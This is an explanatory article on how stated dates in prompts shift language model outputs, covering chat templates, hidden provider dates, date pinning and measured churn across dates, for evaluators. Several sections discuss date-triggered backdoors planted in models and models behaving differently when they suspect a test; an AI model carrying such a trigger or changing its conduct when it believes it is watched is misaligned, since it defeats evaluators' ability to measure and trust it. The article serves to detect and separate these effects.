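# Calendar and date cues as triggers for changes in AI model behaviour

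## What a date cue is and why a model might respond to one

A date cue is anything in a language model's input from which the model can infer the date or the season. It can be explicit, such as a line reading "Today is 24 December 2026", or indirect, such as a file timestamp or a remark about Christmas shopping. Language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and behind most current coding tools. Developers often supply the date so that the assistant can work out what "next Tuesday" means or how old a news item is. But the date may also change behaviour unrelated to the calendar. In 2023 some users claimed that ChatGPT was doing less work because it was on a "winter break", and researchers have since trained models to misbehave only when the input indicates a certain date. Evaluators, the people who measure how models behave, may blame the date when behaviour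 changes from one day to the next, but the cause is often something else.

### How a model turns its input into text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Software generates whole essays and programs by repeatedly picking one of these tokens, adding it to the end, and running the model again on the longer text.

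The model computes p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the probability of token t given all the tokens before it. A date near the top of the input is among those earlier tokens, so the model uses it in predicting every token of the answer, whether or not the question concerns time.

Picking the next token can involve chance. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model given the text "so long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". Software that samples from these probabilities will write "the" about a third of the time. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, here "all". Evaluators like it because it removes the randomness in sampling, so any difference between two runs must have another cause.

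Nothing in the loop tracks the date. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, and these then stay fixed, so the same text produces the same probabilities in March as in December, apart from small rounding differences. The training cutoff is the date after which the model's training text contains little or nothing. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a training data cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of 1 September 2026, a gap of more than two months. A model asked for the year without any date cue can only rely on its training, and *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) finds that chat models then tend to name a year close to the end of their training data.

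### How a date reaches the model

A date cue usually reaches the model through the system prompt, text that comes before the user's message and tells the model about its role and situation. Users rarely see this text. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude website and mobile apps use a system prompt to give the model the current date at the start of every conversation. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found a single placeholder for the date and time a few lines from the end of the published prompt for Fable 5.1. The sentence containing it instructs the model to answer as a well-informed person from June 2026 would when talking to someone on the later date inserted there, so the developer wants the date to influence the answers. Willison also concludes that Anthropic leaves important parts of the full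 prompt unpublished, and those parts could contain other date cues.

A stated date is a date that the input gives as today's date. Software can insert this date, so nobody has to type it. Models that people download and run themselves come with a chat template, code that turns a conversation into the model's input. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) describes templates from Meta, IBM, OpenAI and others that read the computer's clock and insert the date before the user's message. Companies that host models can do the same on their servers. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3, accessed through the hosting service OpenRouter with an empty system prompt, gave the correct date when asked.

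Other date cues appear in user messages, tool outputs and documents. A user may write that it is Christmas Eve and the fix has to go out tonight. A coding assistant may run a tool that lists recent changes to a project, with a date on every entry. A document may have a date in its header or mention an election result. These cues can conflict. For example, the system prompt may state 24 December while the newest file in the project dates from July.

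### Six explanations for a worse answer on 24 December

Suppose a company gives its programmers a coding assistant that runs on a model hosted by another firm, and the system prompt includes the current date. On Wednesday 23 December 2026, a programmer asks for a function that merges overlapping bookings and a job that emails the result on the next working day. The assistant returns a correct function with tests. On Thursday 24 December, it answers the same request with a shorter function that has no tests and fails when two bookings start at the same time.

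One pair of answers shows very little, because if the model samples its output, two answers given the same date might differ just as much. The evaluator should send each version of the prompt many times or use greedy decoding, and in either case should test a hundred coding tasks instead of one. If there is still a difference, it could have arisen in six ways.

**The task depends on the date.** Some of the change may be correct. The next working day after the 23rd is the 24th, but in a country that closes for Christmas Day, the next working day after Thursday the 24th is Monday the 28th. A marking script that accepts only "tomorrow" will mark that correct answer wrong. Answers to factual questions can also depend on the date. *ViAdminShift* (2026) is a set of test questions about Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, where the right name for a place depends on whether the question concerns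 the old map or the new one. An evaluator would expect this kind of change to appear in the part of the answer that involves time, to be correct by the calendar, and to disappear once the request names the target day. In the example, this explanation can account for the emailing job but not for the missing tests or the bug.

**Any edit to the prompt can change the output.** Suppose that at one point in writing a function, the model gives one token a probability of 0.41 and another 0.40. Changing "23" to "24" in the system prompt shifts both probabilities slightly, so the second token becomes the more likely one and greedy decoding selects it. Every later token builds on that choice, and the function ends up following a different plan, which has a flaw. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that models may be sensitive to any change in the system prompt, and that the date is one that changes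 without the user's knowledge. If so, across a hundred tasks some answers should get worse and others better, while the average hardly moves. Results for 24 December should be no more unusual than those for 11 March, and rewording a harmless sentence in the system prompt should do about as much damage as changing the date.

**The model learned an association.** A model trained to predict text learns which things tend to occur together. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a model that links professors with male pronouns because its training text often refers to a professor as "he". Dates can have associations too, and van Adrichem and colleagues study how a year in a sentence affects whether a model favours the past or future tense for the following verb. In ordinary writing, late December is associated with closed offices and work that can wait until January, which might conceivably make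 a model's code worse. The "winter break" claim was based on this idea. If it is right, an evaluator should see a consistent decline over many tasks. The decline should depend more on the date's meaning than its spelling, so "Christmas Eve", "24/12" and a remark about wrapping presents should all have some effect. Neighbouring days should show it too. A good answer on the 23rd and a poor one on the 24th therefore count slightly against a general December effect, though Christmas Eve may have associations of its own.

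**Someone may have planted a trigger.** A trigger is a feature of the input that switches a model from one pattern of behaviour to another. It can be harmless. For example, the words "in brief" are a trigger if they turn an assistant's essays into single sentences. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has deliberately trained or edited into a model and that appears only when its trigger is present. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the standard example in its glossary, an image classifier that an attacker has trained to give a chosen label to images containing a small square of white pixels. A planted date trigger uses a date, a range of dates or some sign of the date instead of the white square.

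NIST adds that such a trigger has to be rare in normal use, since otherwise ordinary users would encounter it and grow suspicious. A future date meets that condition until it arrives, when all users encounter it at once. The evaluator would expect behaviour to change sharply between two stated dates and the same specific fault to appear repeatedly. The firing rate, the share of runs with the trigger in which the behaviour appears, should be high. The false firing rate, the same share for runs without the trigger, should be close to zero. A hundred booking functions that all break on equal start times would fit this pattern, while a vague drop in effort would fit it less well.

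**The date makes the model suspect a test.** Test suspicion is a model's belief, stated or detectable, that its situation is a test or a simulation. This belief may change the model's behaviour, for better or worse. A model has no clock, so it can find a false date suspicious only if the date conflicts with something else in the input or in its training. An evaluator creates such a conflict by replaying the Christmas Eve request the following July with that July's timestamps all over the project files. Signs of test suspicion are remarks about tests or simulations in the model's written reasoning, a change in behaviour that disappears once all the cues agree, and a similar change when the prompt looks staged for reasons unrelated to the date. This explanation is initially weak for the programmer who really was working on 24 December with real files, but it matters more for anyone who investigates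 afterwards.

**The service changed.** The company's assistant depends on another firm's servers, and that firm may have switched to a new version of the model, edited a hidden prompt or shortened the permitted answers. Anthropic, for example, updates the system prompt of its Claude apps from time to time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces much of the variation in hosted models to server load. A server handles requests in batches, the size of the batch affects how the arithmetic rounds, and the rounding can tip a close choice between tokens even with greedy decoding. Traffic is presumably unusual on Christmas Eve, but that alone would make the answers more varied, not steadily worse. If a change in the service caused the decline, the quality of the answers should follow the real date, regardless of the date stated to the model.

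### Telling the explanations apart

In the example the stated date and the real date changed together, so the programmer's two answers cannot separate their effects. An evaluator can separate them by changing one date at a time. On 24 December, the evaluator sends the request with the stated date put back to the 23rd. If the answers stay poor, the service is the most likely cause. If they recover, the evaluator saves the full prompt and sends it again in July, with 24 December still as the stated date. Testers call this pinning the date, which means fixing the stated date so that every run of a test sends the same prompt. It works only if the host does not add a date of its own.

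Next, an evaluator can run a date sweep, which repeats the same tasks under many stated dates and keeps everything else fixed. Two easy controls are to change a harmless phrase while keeping the date, and to remove the date but mention Christmas in passing. The table shows the results an evaluator would expect under each explanation over a large set of tasks.

| Explanation | 24 December prompt, sent again in July | Stated dates of 23 and 25 December | Harmless rewording, same date | Mention of Christmas, no date |
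|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task depends on the date | Change returns | Answers move as the calendar requires | No change in the date-related part | Change only where the words fix the day |
| Any edit perturbs the output | Same mix of better and worse answers | A different mix, of similar size | A different mix, of similar size | A different mix, of similar size |
| Learned association | Decline returns | Similar decline, perhaps weaker | Little effect on the average | Some decline |
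| Planted trigger | Fault returns | Normal, unless the trigger covers a range | Fault persists | Usually normal |
| Test suspicion | Change appears or grows | Similar change if these dates clash as badly | Change persists while the clash does | Change only if the words clash with other cues |
| Service changed | Decline gone, if the service has recovered | No difference between dates sent on the same day | No effect on the average | No effect on the average |

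In real cases, two of the table's explanations can hold at once. For example, a provider may update its model on the same day that a planted trigger fires. A July replay is weak evidence if the provider has since replaced the model, which is a good reason to run the crossed test on the day and save the complete prompts.

A learned association and a planted trigger are the hardest explanations to tell apart. A planted trigger may also respond to nearby dates or talk of Christmas if its maker trained it imprecisely, and a learned association can be narrower than expected. Planting is more likely if the behaviour changes abruptly at a particular date and the fault is specific and useful to someone, but these signs do not show that anybody intended it. To show intent, the evaluator needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as the training data or an earlier copy of the model that writes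 the same function correctly on 24 December.

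## Finding and fixing every date the model sees

If an evaluator resends the Christmas Eve request in July, the test is fair only if the July input contains the same dates as the December one. The evaluator writes only part of that input. The chat template, the company hosting the model and the model's tools can each add a date, so the evaluator has to find all the dates before fixing any of them.

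### Reading the full prompt

The evaluator should start with the text the model receives after the chat template has been applied. If the model runs on the evaluator's machine, a few lines of code will print this text. Printing it with the computer's clock set to two different days and comparing the copies shows which lines depend on the clock.

Zahran and colleagues give an example with Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. Its prompt template adds a line with the model's training cutoff, December 2023, followed by a line with the current date. That second line ends in "10 Feb 2025" on one day and "12 Feb 2025" two days later, and the rest of the prompt is identical. The test question asks for the zeros of x² + 1 in an arithmetic that has only the numbers 0 and 1, so that 1 + 1 equals 0. With the 10 February date, the model calculates that 1² + 1 is 2, treats 2 as different from 0, and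 answers that there are no zeros. With the 12 February date, it correctly answers x = 1. An evaluator who ran the same script on both days would have no reason to suspect that the prompt had changed.

Comparing two printouts will miss a date that stays the same. Llama-3.1's template writes 26 July 2024 unless the caller supplies another date, so the prompt in a test run in December 2026 may contain a date more than two years old. The templates for IBM's Granite and Mistral's model put the date in a default system prompt, which disappears when the evaluator supplies a system prompt. Comparing either model with and without a custom system prompt therefore also changes whether the template gives it today's date.

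Other software may add a date before the template runs. Open WebUI, a chat interface that people can host themselves, puts the date, time and weekday into the system prompt by default. Including the time makes repetition even harder, because the prompt changes with every request. It can also disrupt caching. Providers store the processed opening of a prompt and charge less when a later prompt opens the same way. In *Caching rate drop after switching to Responses API*, a developer found that the share of input that came from this cache had fallen from 40% to zero, and traced the drop to the time of day, which the app had begun adding to its prompts. An unexplained drop in caching may therefore mean that something early in the prompt has started to vary. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a diagnostic tool, generally available since September, that gives reasons for such drops.

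### Asking the model for the date

Many evaluators use a hosted model through an API, so they can print what they send but not what the provider adds. To check whether the provider adds the date, they can leave the system prompt empty, turn off all tools and ask for today's date. If the model answers correctly on two different days, its input almost certainly contains the date.

Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, tried this on GPT-5 and got the correct date. Given a system prompt telling it to speak French, the model returned the same date in French, so the custom prompt had not replaced the hidden one. *TO OPENAI*, a complaint posted on OpenAI's forum that month, reproduces the hidden text, which begins with a training cutoff of October 2024 and the current date.

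Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got the correct date from Qwen3 through OpenRouter. A reader could not have predicted this from Qwen3's default template, which inserts no date. The model also had no tools or internet access, so they conclude that the provider inserts the date on its servers.

A wrong answer is less informative. A year close to the training cutoff suggests that the input contains no date. So does a reply that the model cannot know the date, but a hidden instruction could also produce that reply.

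The evaluator should ask again with the tools that the real test will use, because attaching a tool can change the date the model sees. *Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context*, a bug report from August 2026, describes an example. A developer working on Bogotá time put the local date, Thursday 13 August, in the system prompt and asked GPT-5.6 Luna what day it was. The model answered correctly, and the input was 61 tokens. After the developer attached OpenAI's web search tool, the input grew to 4,497 tokens. The model did not use the tool, but it answered Friday 14 August, the date in UTC, the international reference time. Stronger wording, a reminder after the user's message and a time zone setting on the tool all failed to restore the local date. Token counts can reveal such additions without relying on the model's account of its own prompt. A count far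 above the length of the text sent means that the provider has added something.

Documentation can also help identify the dates a model sees. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* advises developers to leave out the current date because the model already has it in UTC. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* does not mention the current date, so an evaluator has to ask the model. In October 2026, OpenAI added an experimental option that gives agents periodic reminders of the current time. It is off by default, but an evaluator should check that nobody has turned it on.

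### Dates in files and tool outputs

A coding assistant reads much more than its opening prompt, and many of the things it reads have dates on them.

| Source of the date | How to find it | How to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment block, a description of the computer that a coding tool may write when a session starts | Save the first request the tool sends | Override the date line or run the tool under a fake clock |
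| File timestamps | List the project's files with their dates | Restore the original timestamps or reset them all |
| Version-control log, the dated record of changes to a project | Print the newest entries | Rebuild the history with chosen dates or leave it out |
| Search results | Read the results for publication dates | Save them once and replay them in every run |
| Commands the model can run | Ask for the time inside the test environment | Set a fake clock there |

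To catch any remaining dates, the evaluator can save everything the model receives in one complete run, including tool outputs, and search it for years, months and weekdays. This search will miss indirect cues, such as an election result or the version number of a software library released last week. Fake clocks can also break secure connections, because a website's certificate is valid only between two dates.

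### Pinning the date

Evaluators have the most control over open-weight models, which they can download and run themselves. Llama's templates accept a setting called date_string. OpenAI's formatting library for its open model gpt-oss has a function that sets the conversation's start date, and the serving program vLLM has a similar optional setting. If a template has no such setting, the evaluator can override the system prompt or edit the template.

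The evaluator can also remove the date. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend doing this where possible, without changing the rest of the template, and otherwise fixing the date and reporting it. In their multiple-choice tests, accuracy without a date fell within the range they had seen across the dates of 2024. Removing the date also means the evaluator doesn't have to choose one, which matters because a score with a fixed date still depends on the date chosen, as Zahran and colleagues point out. But if the deployed assistant always receives a date, a test without one uses a prompt that the assistant never receives in use. Removing the date also doesn't work for a task that involves the next working day, or for testing how a model behaves when the date is 24 December.

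An evaluator using an API can add a date but often cannot remove the provider's. The position of the added date can also change between models. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI puts the text of the "instructions" field after the rest of the input, so a date there no longer comes first. Putting the date in a developer message at the start of the input keeps it first. GPT-6.2 also rejects the temperature setting, which controls randomness in sampling, so the evaluator cannot request greedy decoding. The best available design is probably to send every version of the prompt many times, in random order, within one UTC day. All of them then get the same hidden date from the provider, although it may still conflict with the dates under test.

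Testers have the least control in consumer apps. The Claude apps insert the date into every conversation, and in July 2024 SPLX got ChatGPT's web version to print a system prompt that contained a date. Changing a laptop's clock will not help if the date comes from a server. The model may also change. OpenAI offers the latest ChatGPT model to API users as chat-latest, and updated it three times between June and October 2026. A user can record what happened on a given day, but cannot repeat the test with only the date changed.

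### When the pinned date contradicts other cues

In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a developer describes testing an agent that reads saved search results and picks the best date to schedule something. The results all came from a single day, so the agent had to treat that day as today. In a simplified test, the developer told four models to act as if it were 6 February 2026. GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 gave that date. GPT-5 mini answered 12 February, explaining that the system message gave this date and took priority over the developer's instruction. The post lists only one answer per model, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Such a conflict can spoil a test because, if the agent books the wrong day, the evaluator can't tell whether it scheduled badly or used the wrong current date.

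The training cutoff stated in a prompt can conflict with other information too. According to users in *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, GPT-5.4's hidden prompt gives a cutoff of June 2024, and the model cites it when declining to confirm later facts. But one user got news from as late as June 2025 without web search. An evaluator who sets a sensible date may therefore be placing it next to a false cutoff that only the provider can correct.

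Zahran and colleagues tested a more extreme conflict by giving Llama-3.2-3B dates in 1941 and 1963 while its template still stated a cutoff of December 2023. The model refused some questions that it had answered correctly under a 2026 date, and sometimes objected to the date itself. Changing the stated cutoff to 1900 restored most of the lost accuracy. A cutoff in the year 3000 also restored part of it, so the order of the two dates cannot fully explain the loss. Dates between 2024 and 2026 did not appear to cause these refusals.

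Evaluators can avoid the obvious conflicts by setting a date later than the training cutoff and the newest file in the task, and by checking that the weekday is right. Future dates are harder to make consistent. A commenter on *You can’t eval GPT5 anymore* notes that nobody knows what next year's internet will look like, so a model with access to a simulated version could find inconsistencies and work out that it is being tested. Past dates are easier if someone saved the material at the time. For the Christmas Eve request, the evaluator would restore the whole project as it stood on 24 December, with its original timestamps and change log. The model may still not accept the date as real.

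### Logging the date and repeating the run

Most evaluators use an evaluation stack, software that sends test questions to a model and scores its answers. In November 2026 Zahran and colleagues published an audit of eleven widely used stacks, based on the stacks' code as of 28 August. None pinned the date by default, and none recorded the prompt's date in a separate field of its results.

Four of the stacks keep the full prompt. HELM stores it in a cache, the Open LLM Leaderboard in restricted logs, and lm-evaluation-harness in logs that the user has to request. Lighteval keeps a cache and also offers logs on request. OpenCompass saves the prompt before the template adds anything, while EvalPlus and BigCodeBench save only the model's answers. The full prompt is needed because the date in it can differ from the date of the run. The leaderboard tested Llama-3.2-3B on 27 September 2024, but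 the date in the logged prompts is 26 July, the template's fallback.

Zahran and colleagues also screened 69 papers accepted at major conferences and found 16 that ran a model whose template inserts the current date. None of the 16 reports which date was in its prompts, although 10 report their decoding settings and 13 name the type of graphics processor. Three of the 16 released code that can set a fixed date, but the papers do not mention this, so a reader cannot tell whether the published results used one. The sample is small and covers only papers that name one of three open model families, so it is weak evidence of how often researchers using other models report the date.

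An evaluator should log the complete prompt for every item, the stated date in its own field, and the versions of the model, template and software. For a hosted model, the evaluator should also log the UTC time and input token count of each request, ask the model for the date at the start and end of the run, and record its answers. A run that continues past midnight UTC may contain two dates. The published report needs only one sentence giving the pinned date, next to the decoding settings.

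The last step is to repeat the run and compare the outputs character by character. With the date and everything else fixed, Zahran and colleagues reproduced every answer exactly for all six models and four benchmarks. If the outputs differ, the evaluator should compare the logged prompts for a date they missed and then check the batch size and software versions.

The repeat should take place on a different day. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 on three sets of questions twice for each of seven dates, and both runs for a date always gave the same score. This is good evidence that the model was stable while the date stayed the same, though the answers can differ even when the scores are equal. But if the provider was adding a hidden date, two runs on the same day would normally contain the same one, so their scores could still match.

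## Measuring how much an irrelevant change of date moves the results

After fixing every date in the input, an evaluator can change only the stated date. Suppose the coding assistant solves 68 of 96 tasks when the stated date is 23 December and 66 when it is 24 December. To find out whether Christmas Eve caused the drop, the evaluator needs to know how much the score changes between dates with no special meaning, such as 11 March and 6 May.

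### Running a date sweep

A date sweep provides that comparison, as long as the correct answers to its tasks do not depend on the date. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026) reports that even administrative dates explicitly marked as irrelevant changed models' answers to questions about dated facts. A sweep that included such questions would measure reasonable uses of the date along with unwanted ones.

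Results on ordinary dates are the baseline for any claim that a particular date is a trigger, because a trigger date should stand out from them. Suppose the evaluator names 24 December in advance, adds 99 dates drawn at random, and finds that 24 December has the lowest score. An ordinary date would come last about one time in a hundred, so this is fairly good evidence of a trigger. It would be no evidence if the evaluator had tested all 100 dates first and then picked the lowest, since some date has to come last. In that case the evaluator should test the date again on new tasks.

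The evaluator also needs to repeat the test for at least one date without changing anything. Thinking Machines found that a hosted model's outputs can vary even with greedy decoding, and with ordinary sampling the differences can be large. If a model solves a task 90% of the time, two identical runs will give different results on it 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) measured how meaningless text in front of a question affects the answer. They asked each question 20 times without the extra text, used those answers to estimate how much change chance alone would produce, and subtracted that amount from their results. An evaluator can do the same with dates. Asking each question only once is risky, since *Beyond the Mean* (2026) found that single runs missed 42% of the items on which performance had reliably changed between model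 versions.

### How items can change while the score stays the same

Churn is the share of test items that switch between correct and incorrect when only the date changes. A model's score may not change when items switch, because it shows how many items the model got right but not which ones. Machine-learning researchers already used the word for predictions that flip when developers update a model (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024, *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*).

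Let cᵢ(a) be 1 if the model answers item i correctly under date a, and 0 if it does not. For n items and two dates a and b:

churn(a, b) = (1/n) × Σᵢ |cᵢ(a) − cᵢ(b)|

Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, count the changes in each direction separately. If R items go from wrong to right and G items go from right to wrong, then:

churn = (R + G) / n

change in score = (R − G) / n

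The table shows a test with ten items, where 1 means correct.

| Stated date | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| 24 December | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 70% |

Items 3 and 6 went from right to wrong, and items 8 and 10 went from wrong to right. The score did not change, but the churn was 40%.

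In real tests too, a score can barely move while many answers change. Mitra and Mahmud were studying prompt revisions, not dates. On a legal test of 49 questions, one revision corrected eight of GPT-4o-mini's answers and made nine others wrong, so the score fell by only one question although 17 results had changed. Those changes matter to a user who needs one particular function to work and to a researcher who studies a model's mistakes one by one.

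### Nine models on every date of 2024

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested nine open-weight models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, on six datasets. They ran the models with every date in 2024, changing nothing else in the prompt. Three of the datasets were multiple-choice tests: MMLU (many academic subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science) and ARC-Challenge (school science). The others were GSM8K (school mathematics problems), HumanEval (writing short Python functions, which are run against tests) and a set of translations from English into German, Finnish and Czech.

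The researchers used a model to screen for questions whose answers depended on the date, and the screen found none. Repeated runs with the same date gave identical answers, so any difference in answers between dates came from the date. For each model and dataset, they reported the gap between the results for the best and worst dates of the year.

| Task | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
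| Multiple choice | 2.5 points | 6.1 points |
| Mathematics | 7.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Code | 4.8 points | 7.3 points |
| Translation | 1.5 to 1.9 BLEU, depending on the language | 2.8 BLEU |

BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues note that papers often report progress in fractions of a BLEU point. Larger models were not more stable across dates, and the biggest, gpt-oss-120b, had the largest gap in multiple choice, mathematics and translation. Changing the stated date from 26 to 27 June also changed the ranking of models on MMLU, with gpt-oss-120b replacing Qwen3-Next at the top and Llama 3.1 70B rising from fifth to third.

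The gaps were larger when the model had to write more. In the multiple-choice tests, the researchers read off the probability of each answer letter, so the date could influence only one token. In a mathematics problem, it could affect every step of the working. To check this, they had Llama 3.1 8B reason step by step before answering the MMLU questions (chain-of-thought prompting). Its scores varied more between dates than before, although the researchers had expected the reasoning to make them more stable. Adding five worked examples to the prompt reduced the average multiple-choice gap only slightly, from 2.5 points to 2.3.

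Most of the answers that changed with the date were ones the model was unsure of. Llama 3.1 8B gave its chosen answer an average probability of 42% on MMLU questions where changing the date changed its answer, and 84% on the rest. But high confidence does not reliably prevent such changes. Gemma 3 4B averaged 89% on the questions where its answer changed.

This fits the explanation that any edit to the prompt can change a model's decision when it is close between options. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with their meaningless text, about 10,000 tokens of invented words. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on each of four benchmarks, but some questions became easier and others harder. A model's uncertainty about a question helped predict how much its performance on it would change, but not whether it would improve or decline.

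GPT-5.1 was the only proprietary model in the sweep by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. They tested it on the three multiple-choice datasets from 3 to 9 December 2025 with an empty system prompt, so that OpenAI's server supplied the date. Scores varied by up to 4% on GPQA. Repeated runs on the same date gave matching scores, so random variation is unlikely to explain the differences. The evidence is still weaker than for the open models because the stated date and the real date changed together, so a change to the servers could also have moved the scores.

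### Why the gap between the best and worst dates is misleading

The 14% figure is the gap between the best and worst of 366 dates. An evaluator who happens to run a test on two different days will usually see a much smaller difference. Testing more dates can widen the gap even if the model's sensitivity stays the same, but can never narrow it.

The gap between a model's best and worst dates exaggerates the effect of a typical change of date. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, that gap was 2.1 points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also report the standard deviation of its scores, which measures how far a typical date lies from the average. It was 0.78% of the mean, or roughly half a point, since the model scores about 67%. If the scores follow a bell curve, two dates picked at random will differ by about 0.6 points on average, less than a third of the gap between the best and worst dates.

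Chance also affects scores more when a test has fewer questions. The paper lists 1,319 questions for GSM8K, but eight of the nine published gaps are whole multiples of 1/132. The sweep therefore probably used about a tenth of the questions, so each would change the score by about three quarters of a percentage point. A 14-point gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring dates of the year would then be a difference of about 19 questions.

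The standard deviation is also a fairer way to compare the date with other causes of variation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU.

| What changed | Standard deviation of accuracy, as a share of the mean |
|---|---|
| Date, all of 2024 | 0.78% |
| Wording of the system prompt, six versions | 0.78% |
| Order of the answer options, five versions | 0.75% |
| Batch size, from 1 to 128 | 0.61% |
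| Numerical precision, three formats | 0.52% |
| Type of graphics processor, three models | 0.48% |

They conclude that the date matters more than batch size, precision or hardware. But the differences are small and come from one model on one test, and three processors give only a rough estimate of the spread. On longer answers, hardware can matter far more. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), Yuan and colleagues found that accuracy on AIME'24, a mathematics contest, varied by up to 9% across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, even with greedy decoding. The table more firmly supports the finding that changing the date has about as much effect as rewording the system prompt.

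### No date was consistently better

If some dates were generally better than others, evaluators could pick a good one. To look for such dates in the multiple-choice results, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues checked whether accuracy rose or fell over the year, whether a date that helped a model on one dataset also helped it on another, and whether a date that helped one model also helped others.

To test for a trend over the year, the researchers calculated a rank correlation between date and accuracy, which is 1 if accuracy rises with every later date, −1 if it falls with every later date, and 0 if there is no trend. The median across 27 combinations of model and dataset was 0.02. In comparisons between models, and also in comparisons between datasets, a date moved both scores to the same side of their yearly averages 51% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They conclude that the date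 acts as noise specific to each model and dataset.

"Noise" is a little too strong a word for individual models, whose trend correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.53. If a model's scores on the 366 dates were independent of each other, almost all correlations would lie within about 0.1 of zero. At least some models therefore did better in one part of the year than in another, though the part differed between models. One plausible reason for these trends is that neighbouring dates share most of their text, so a model that is sensitive to the word "January" will be affected on all 31 dates that contain it.

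The tests also provide little evidence about any single day, because one bad date in 366 would barely affect them. A shared bad month would be only slightly easier to detect. If every model had scored below its average on every day of December and otherwise agreed only by chance, the rate of agreement would have been about 54%.

### What happens between two ordinary dates

Zahran and colleagues measured how much an evaluator's results could differ by accident because the date changed. They tested six open-weight models on a four-subject part of MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and IFEval, which tests whether answers follow explicit instructions such as a minimum length. Each of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark had 96 items. They used greedy decoding with a baseline date and eight random dates from 2024 to 2026, and compared all 36 pairs of dates.

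The median churn was 6.6%, or about six items out of 96, and the highest was 23.7%. Accuracy typically moved by only 2.3 points because most of the flips cancelled out. Chance would produce a similar change. If six items flip and each is equally likely to go in either direction, the score changes by just under two items on average, or about 2 points. The drop from 68 to 66 tasks on Christmas Eve is therefore ordinary for a change of date.

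The wording of the answers changed far more often than their correctness. Depending on the model, between 38% and 81% of final answers differed in wording between two dates. Such differences are therefore common when an evaluator compares answers from two days, and they are not evidence of a trigger.

Moving the date by one day gave a median churn of 4.3%. Changing the batch size from 32 to 8 with the date fixed gave 4.2%. The table shows the average churn for each model.

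| Model | Two dates from 2024 to 2026 | Two consecutive days | Same date, different batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.0% | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.3% | 3.6% | 4.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 15.9% | 16.0% | 16.4% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 5.9% | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 9.5% | 8.9% | 8.6% |

The results for the last four models in the table change by about the same amount whether the date moves by a day, the date moves by a year, or only the batch size changes. An evaluator would expect this if these models react to the fact that something changed, and not to what the date means.

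Unlike in the other models, a one-day change in the two Llama models flipped about half as many items as a change between two random dates. Zahran and colleagues also measured how much each date from 2024 to 2026 shifted the models' next-token probabilities. For the Llama models, the month mattered most. January dates shifted Llama-3.2-3B's output five times as much as its median date did, and December dates about twice as much. For Mistral and gpt-oss-20B, the year mattered most, and for SmolLM3, no part of the date stood out.

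Nobody yet knows why January has this effect. The model may be reacting to months close to the December 2023 cutoff in its template. The effect may instead come from the July baseline the researchers used to measure every shift, since January is about as far from July as a month can be. A second baseline in another month would help to separate these explanations.

A large shift in probabilities does not necessarily make answers worse. For each combination of model and benchmark, Zahran and colleagues scored the six plausible dates with the largest shifts. None caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy, but with only 96 items each, the tests could easily have failed to detect a real loss of a few points. Scores on the best and worst plausible dates differed by a median of 6.2 points, although gpt-oss-20B ranged from 49% to 73% on IFEval. On its worst date, 2 February 2024, it failed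 to reach a final answer on 42 of the 96 items, compared with 28 on the baseline date. An optimised search over all years found dates that were much more harmful to the Llama models, but these were outside the range an evaluator would use by accident.

### Effects on judges, monitors and stored attacks

Many evaluators use a language model to judge answers that have no single correct form. Zahran and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 pairs of answers that a model had written to the same IFEval prompt under two dates. They showed each pair in both orders and counted a winner only if the judge chose the same answer both times. When two plausible dates produced different answers, the judge picked a winner in 61% to 73% of comparisons, depending on the model. It never picked one in 12 control comparisons between identical answers, but the study did not test answers that differed for another reason, such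 as a new batch size. Those answers might have produced winners just as often.

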